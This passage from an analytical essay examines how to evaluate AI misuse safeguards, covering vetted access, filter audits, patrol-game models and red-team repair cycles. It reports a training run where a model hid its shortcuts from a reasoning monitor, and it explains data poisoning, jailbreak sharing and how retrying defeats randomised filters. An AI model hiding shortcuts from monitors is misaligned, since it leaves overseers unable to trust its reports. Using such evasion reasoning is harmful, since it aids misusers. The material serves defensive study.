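The September report explains why a developer might want this arrangement. Two researchers used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, and the biology filter mostly didn't block them, as Anthropic had intended. The same work could lead to painkillers or poisons, and a filter can't reliably detect how a scientist plans to use the answer. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

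Vetting changes who the adversary is. An attacker who wants Mythos needs a convincing application, a stolen login or a colleague at an approved organisation more than a clever prompt. Criminals have already started looking for such routes. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of accessing an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. A credible employer doesn't guarantee that a user is safe, since the people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists.

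The safeguards therefore need different tests. A red team for a vetted programme should submit false applications and, with the customers' consent, try to take over approved accounts. Comparing bans per user on Mythos and Fable would reveal little about either set of safeguards, because the two groups of users are so different. But vetting makes some measurements easier because the developer knows how many organisations it has approved and who they are, so it can calculate a rate and ask them about anything suspicious.

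Vetting can also change how well the public model's filters appear to work. Suppose 1,000 people ask Fable for attack code, and 10 of them are criminals. If the filter blocks everyone, 1 percent of the people it blocks are criminals. If 900 of the legitimate users then move to Mythos, the same filter blocks 10 criminals and 90 legitimate users. Criminals are now 10 percent of those blocked, though neither they nor the filter have changed.

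### A parallel from training

Penalising a model can also make the record look better than the model's behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too, the text it produces while working out an answer. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

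A monitor that counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have shown a large improvement. The fish vendors in Chile created a similar false appearance of improvement when they moved banned hake from their counters into coolers. Google could see the problem because it had some way to recognise shortcuts the model didn't mention.

The causes are different, though. A vendor notices the inspectors and decides to hide the fish. Training adjusts the model's weights to make penalised outputs less likely, which can favour silent shortcuts over openly discussed ones without the model intending to hide anything. A human misuser can also move to another company, which the model can't do, and can warn friends. The developer can restore an earlier copy of the model and repeat the run without the penalty, but nobody can make such a clean comparison with people who have already learned about a safeguard.

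### Auditing what the filters miss

To estimate how much misuse its filters miss, a developer can have people check a random sample of the conversations that the filters didn't flag. Suppose the filters flag 1,000 out of a million conversations, and reviewers confirm that 200 of those are misuse. The reviewers then read a random sample of 10,000 from the other 999,000 and find 2 more cases. That suggests the filters missed about 200 cases, so they caught roughly half of the misuse.

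Because the sample contains only two cases, the true number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 720, which means the filters caught between 22 and 89 percent of cases. Reviewers can narrow the range by sampling more heavily from conversations that the filters scored as slightly suspicious, then weighting the results to correct for it. They should also sample whole accounts, or groups of linked accounts, because they could read every message from the buyer in Moscow separately without noticing anything wrong. Some customers have agreements that the developer will store none of their conversations, so no later audit can cover those conversations.

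Testers could also open accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse, without telling the enforcement staff, much as researchers hid dummy snares in Cambodia. If the staff catch 12 of 40, they probably catch about 30 percent of similar real accounts. The result won't apply to kinds of misuse the testers haven't thought of.

### Introducing safeguards in stages

Developers could also learn from introducing a safeguard gradually and choosing at random where it starts. Applying it to a random half of all accounts would fail against people who have many. If each of the Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts had an even chance of getting a stricter filter, the chance that all of them would get it would be about 1 in 537 million. The operator could move the work to the accounts without the filter, and the safeguard would look very effective even though total misuse hadn't changed.

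Assigning the safeguard by country would reduce the problem, but many misusers disguise their location. Switching it on for everyone during randomly chosen periods avoids both problems, but each period must be long enough for people to react. The chikungunya platform's operator regained access within days and took weeks to redirect questions to other models, so a one-week trial would have measured the disruption but not the recovery.

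No developer should remove a filter against biological weapons to measure its effect. But a company that can't introduce an extra measure everywhere at once can randomize the order, as an airport agency could. For example, Anthropic can require suspicious users to prove their identity. If it had enough staff to check only some of them each month, it could choose them at random, treating linked accounts as one user.

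### Outcomes recorded by others

None of these methods shows what happened after misusers left the developer's platform. To find out, researchers need records from victims, police, banks and other companies. OpenAI's February report describes a romance scam in Cambodia. What the scammers typed into ChatGPT suggested that they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify those figures. Complaints to the police could help verify them, and could show whether the scam shrank after the ban or returned a few weeks later. Researchers could use similar scams whose accounts were still open as the comparison group.

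Companies already exchange some information, as OpenAI's tip about Kenya shows. If they recorded incidents in the same format and gave the records to an independent body, that body could check whether people banned by one company appeared at another. The think tank CSIS proposes in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that government and industry build a system to track cyber breaches. This would capture some of the harm done with open models, which people can run without leaving a record at a developer. But victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so the system would need investigators who could find out.

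Even a good measure of harm doesn't show how much of it the AI caused. Anthropic and OpenAI both grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 for a campaign confined to one community on one platform to 6 for the widest impact. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America a 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it for the campaign's content. Closing their accounts may have made those reports harder to write without much reducing the campaign's impact.

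## How far do the lessons of patrol games carry over to AI safeguards?

AI companies don't have enough people to check every piece of training data, test every use of a model or read every suspicious conversation. An airport with eight terminals and three dog teams has a similar shortage. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that companies could plan their oversight of AI as a security game, spreading limited checks over the places where a strategic opponent might attack. Their paper, published in the "Blue Sky Ideas Track" of a 2026 conference, proposes a research programme and reports no experiments or field tests.

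### Three proposals

One proposal applies patrol games to the people who compare a model's answers to help train it. The targets are their judgements, and the attacker is a rater who chooses which ones to falsify. The more an unchecked false judgement changes the model, the more the attacker gains. The defender commits in advance to a policy for rechecking judgements, which most often checks influential ones and those from raters with unusual records. Kim and colleagues want some of these checks to be random, because attackers can learn to write examples that pass a fixed filter.

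Random checks work well on small datasets but badly on the huge collections of text from which models first learn. If hostile raters have falsified 1 percent of 100,000 judgements, a random sample of 500 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one false judgement, though the auditor still has to recognise it. Kim and colleagues cite research in which about 250 poisoned examples were enough for an attack, even as datasets grew. If those 250 were among a billion documents, an auditor who read a million at random would have only a 22 percent chance of seeing any of them.

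For testing before release, the targets are areas of use such as coding, medicine and law. The defender divides human experts and weaker AI models among these areas to try to make the model fail. The payoffs depend on how much harm an undetected failure would do, since errors may be more common in coding but more damaging in medicine. The attacker can be a person who looks for the least tested area, or a way to represent uncertainty about where failures will happen.

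The best review plan depends on whether the company faces an attacker or accidents. Suppose an undetected failure does 6 units of harm in medicine and 3 in coding, and the reviewers can cover one area at a time. As in the two-target game, the best plan against an attacker puts them on medicine two thirds of the time and limits the average harm to 2 units per failure. If failures are accidents and nine in ten happen in coding, that plan still averages 2 units, while keeping the reviewers on coding would average only 0.6. Accidents don't shift to the unreviewed area, so guarding against that shift wastes the reviewers' effort.

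The last proposal is for companies that run several models. The targets are tasks, and the defender assigns a model to each one, since the company can't afford to use its most reliable model for everything. The attacker sends harmful prompts to the tasks handled by less capable models, and the payoffs depend on how much harm a failure at each task would do. But for misuse, a less capable model can be the safer choice because it is less able to help an attacker do harm.

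Kim and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties, most of which concern the payoffs. To audit training data, a company would have to estimate how much each judgement changes the finished model, and the raters may be colluding. In testing, the payoffs should reflect rare disasters as well as average error, and some failures appear only when a model combines several tasks. When choosing between models, the company doesn't know in advance how often each one fails, and the range of possible tasks is open-ended. Payoffs were easier to estimate for ARMOR, because its developers could ask experts to value eight terminals.

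### Earlier attempts in cybersecurity

Researchers have already tried to apply patrol games to computing. Sinha, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *From physical security to cybersecurity*, describe games for choosing which network traffic to inspect and how many decoy computers to install. They also describe "audit games", in which an organisation such as a hospital checks whether its staff had good reason to open private records. The organisation chooses how often to check and how severely to punish, but severe punishments make the workplace hostile.

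In *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) reviewed 80 papers in the field and reported that, to their knowledge, defenders hardly use its methods. To calculate an equilibrium, a defender needs to know the attacker's abilities and preferences, but often doesn't know who the attacker is. The reviewers recommend building models around information that defenders already have, such as imperfect alarms and standard severity scores. They didn't check the methods against real attacks, so their review helps explain why defenders rarely use them but doesn't show that they would fail.

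### Repeated testing and repair

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, start from what AI developers already do: testers find an attack that works, the developer repairs the safeguard, and the testers try again. They ask when this process will stop every attack in a finite set of *N*. Their answer depends on three assumptions:

- In each round, testers have at least a probability *ε* of finding any given attack that still works.
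- The developer repairs every weakness that testers find before the next round.
- Later updates never undo a repair.

An attack then has at most a (1 − *ε*)ᵗ chance of still working after *t* rounds. The chance that at least one of the *N* attacks still works can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(any attack still works after *t* rounds) ≤ *N*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ

Suppose there are 10,000 attacks and testers have a 1 percent chance of finding each one in a given round. To be 95 percent confident that none is left, the developer needs about 1,200 rounds, according to the paper's simplified formula, ln(*N*/0.05)/*ε*, where *N* is the number of attacks and *ε* is the chance of finding each one in a round. At one round a day, that would take more than three years. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5, and repairs to one model may not all carry over to the next.

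The number of rounds needed depends much more on how hard the attacks are to find than on how many there are. Doubling the number of attacks to 20,000 adds only about 69 rounds, but lowering the chance of discovery to 0.1 percent raises the total to about 12,200. The assumed chance of discovery also has to hold for the best-hidden attack. If testers had a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of finding one particular attack, that attack would have an 89 percent chance of still working after 1,221 rounds.

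The result also changes if updates undo earlier repairs. If each round's update reopened 1 in 10,000 of the repaired attacks, about 99 of the 10,000 attacks would be open at any time, however long testing continued.

Testers can stop all the attacks much sooner if each repair stops a whole family of them. Suppose testers try one of the 10,000 attacks at random each round. If each repair stops only the attack they tried, stopping all of them takes about 98,000 rounds on average. If the attacks form 100 equal families and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 519 rounds.

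Majumdar and Chavan proved these results and checked the main ones by computer, but they assumed the discovery and repair rates instead of measuring them. Taylor and colleagues warned that proofs of optimality "may be largely irrelevant" to evaluating security systems in use. The same caution applies here, because a correct proof doesn't show that a particular company's repairs last.

The assumption about lasting repairs is the easiest to check. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks and a set of harmless requests. Every update has to block all the attacks and allow all the harmless requests, so a developer can't pass by blocking everything. As with any fixed list, though, passing doesn't show that the repairs stop new variations of the attacks.

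### When the set of attacks keeps growing

New features make new attacks possible. A model that can read longer conversations, for instance, gives attackers more room to steer it with misleading examples. Majumdar and Chavan show that if every attack remains discoverable, the developer will eventually stop each one but may never have all of them stopped at the same time.

Suppose each round adds five new attacks, and testers still have a 1 percent chance per round of finding each open one. An attack stays open for 100 rounds on average, so about 500 are open at any time. The developer could truthfully report that it eventually blocks every attack, yet an attacker would always have hundreds to look for. A guarantee that each attack will eventually be blocked is therefore much weaker than a guarantee that the system is secure on a given day.

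Developers also learn of some attacks because someone has used them to cause harm, and by then a repair can only prevent the same attack from happening again.

### Can investment deter attackers?

Majumdar and Chavan also model an attacker who decides whether searching for a weakness is worth the cost. The defender commits to a rate *m* of finding weaknesses first and a rate *μ* of repairing them after a break-in. The attacker sees both rates and then chooses how hard to search. The attacker won't search at all if

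*mμ* ≥ *vr*/*k*

where *v* is the attacker's gain per unit of time while a weakness stays usable, *r* is the rate at which one unit of effort finds a weakness, and *k* is the cost of that effort. The defender can deter the attacker through either rate, because faster repairs make a successful break-in less valuable.

The table uses one of the paper's illustrative settings, in which *vr*/*k* is 4 and each unit of time under attack costs the defender 8. Raising the discovery rate by 1 costs 1.5, and raising the repair rate by 1 costs 2.

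| Defender's plan | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of a break-in | Extra spending | Expected loss from attacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Lowest total cost | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Cheapest way to deter | 2.31 | 1.73 | 0% | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

Full deterrence costs less in total here than spending nothing extra. But it requires 2.03 more spending than the plan with the lowest total cost, and prevents only 1.63 more in losses. A company that counts only its own losses might therefore accept some break-ins. If misuse would mostly harm other people, the company will spend too little unless a regulator or the threat of lawsuits makes it account for that harm.

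Attackers may also try harder as the defence improves. If the repair rate stays at 1 and the discovery rate rises from 0.25 to 1, the attacker searches a third harder to keep up, but the chance of a break-in falls from 75 to 50 percent. A company that judged its safeguards by the amount of attack activity would think they were getting worse.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that a deterred attacker will switch to another company's model, or that someone who finds a jailbreak will sell it. If selling a jailbreak makes it 100 times as valuable, the developer would have to be ten times as fast at both discovering and repairing it to deter people from looking for one.

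### How do patrols and AI safeguards differ?

The table compares patrol games with AI safeguards and shows how each difference affects evaluation. The ratings are based on reasoning, not on a study comparing the two.

| | Patrols | AI safeguards | Evaluating AI safeguards is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | A list of places | An open-ended range of requests | Harder |
| Probing | Slow and risky | Cheap and usually safe | Easier |
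| Sharing | One success rarely helps others | One jailbreak can help thousands | Harder |
| Attacker's location | Near the target | Anywhere | Harder |
| Records | What patrols happen to see | Most conversations | Easier |
| Repairs | Slow | Sometimes within hours | Harder, because results go out of date |
| Experiments | Few and long | Many, on copies of the system | Easier |

A company can list the harms it wants to prevent, such as help with biological weapons, but not every way to ask for that help. Another difference is that a patrol can't be everywhere, while a filter can read every message. Attackers get past the filter by finding the right wording, not an unguarded place. The patrol model fits better when human attention is scarce, as when staff choose which accounts to investigate.

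Probing that takes little time or effort helps attackers, but it also makes their behaviour easier to study. In MIRI's interview *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications* (2014), Tambe explained that his group couldn't run thousands of controlled experiments on patrol systems in use, so one of its substitutes was a simulated attacker that learned patterns in the schedules. An AI developer can let an attacking program learn from the real safeguard. The program gets feedback in seconds, whereas drivers in Rajasthan took up to two weeks to learn where the checkpoints were, so a test of a few days can include a lot of adaptation.

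Success rates are misleading when attackers can share what works. A smuggler who avoids today's patrol learns little that will help a friend tomorrow, because the software will have drawn a new schedule, whereas a jailbreak can keep working for everyone until the developer blocks it. If one person uses a jailbreak at first and the number of users doubles every day, 8 people will be using it after three days and 1,024 after ten. Evaluators should therefore measure how quickly the developer notices and blocks a jailbreak, as well as how hard it is to find.

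Evaluators of patrols in a wildlife park can choose a comparison area that is too far away for poachers to reach, but evaluators of AI safeguards can't do the same, because attackers can work from anywhere and can always turn to another company's model.

Stored conversations are much more useful than rangers' logs for testing a change, because a developer can run a new filter on last month's messages, while rangers can't learn what a new patrol route would have found last month. The developer's test gives a good estimate of false alarms, since most ordinary users have no reason to change what they ask. But it is a poor guide to how much protection the filter will provide, because attackers wrote their messages to get past the old filter and will write different ones for the new filter.

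### Are random checks still useful?

Random patrols work partly because people who are caught are heavily punished. If a check catches each attempt with probability *c*, an attacker who keeps trying will fail *c*/(1 − *c*) times on average before succeeding. At 90 percent, that is nine failures. A smuggler would probably be in prison long before then, but a misuser who can replace a banned account for $20 would have spent only $180. If the attack is worth $1,000, the check has to catch more than 98 percent of attempts to make the attack unprofitable. If a new account cost $200, about 83 percent would be enough.

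Randomness can help an attacker who can retry without penalty. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied defences that add random noise to an image before a classifier labels it. An attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one attempt to succeed. In tests of one such defence, a version that always used the same noise resisted repeated attempts better than the random version.

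The same arithmetic applies to a filter for an AI model. If the filter makes a fresh random decision each time and blocks a harmful request 90 percent of the time, an attacker who sends the same request ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting it through at least once. If the filter always makes the same decision about the same request, repeating the request doesn't help the attacker, though rewording it might.

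Randomness did help in another of the image tests, where attackers knew how the defence worked and designed their images to beat it. The classifier labelled 88 percent of the images correctly with fresh noise each time, compared with 67 percent when the noise never changed. But alternating between two noise patterns gave 83 percent, so most of the benefit required little randomness. Lucas and colleagues tested image classifiers, so their percentages may not apply to chatbots.

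Random checks are most useful when the attacker can't see the result and immediately try again. A company can recheck a random sample of its raters' judgements, or have staff review randomly chosen accounts a few days later. It should be more careful about making a filter's immediate answer random.

### Defences that attackers know about

Patrol planners assume that attackers will learn the odds of meeting a patrol. Kim and colleagues recommend that data auditors make a similar assumption, because raters can often work out which kinds of judgement get rechecked. A policy that works when attackers know part of it will probably also work when they know less.

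This lesson carries over well, but it doesn't justify publishing everything. A smuggler who knows the odds still doesn't know where tomorrow's patrol will be, but an attacker with a copy of a filter can test prompts on it until one passes, without leaving any record at the company. A developer can publish its rules for banning accounts, keep the filter private, and still test how well the filter would work if it leaked.

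Developers can measure how much a safeguard depends on secrecy by giving a full description of it to a random half of their red teams. If the informed teams typically break it in 8 hours and the others take 40, most of the delay depends on secrecy. An airport couldn't realistically run the same experiment on its patrols, because it would have to disclose the patrol odds to some terrorists and not others.

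### Reporting results for different attackers

Publishing results for a range of attackers, as PROTECT's developers did, is even more useful for AI safeguards than for patrols. The parameter *λ*, which describes how consistently an attacker chooses the best target, matters less when the attacker can try every option. Evaluators should instead vary the attacker's skill, budget, time and knowledge of the safeguard, and whether the attacker can buy a jailbreak.

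Evaluators should also repeat the tests as attackers' tools improve. In Majumdar and Chavan's example, a discovery rate of 2 and a repair rate of 2 are just enough to deter an attacker. If new software lets the attacker search ten times as fast for the same money, the chance of a break-in rises from zero to 68 percent, even though the defence hasn't changed.
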